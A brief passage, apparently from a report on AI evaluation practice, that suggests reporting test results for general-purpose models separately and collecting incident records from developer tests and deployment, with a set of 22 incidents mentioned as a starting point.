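Teams using capability lists should receive the model's test results from the time, but these won't exist for most single-purpose software. The organiser should therefore report results for general-purpose models separately, and include incidents from both developers' own tests and deployment. Bouke's 22 incidents would be a starting point, though they are too few for a reliable comparison and many are now well known.
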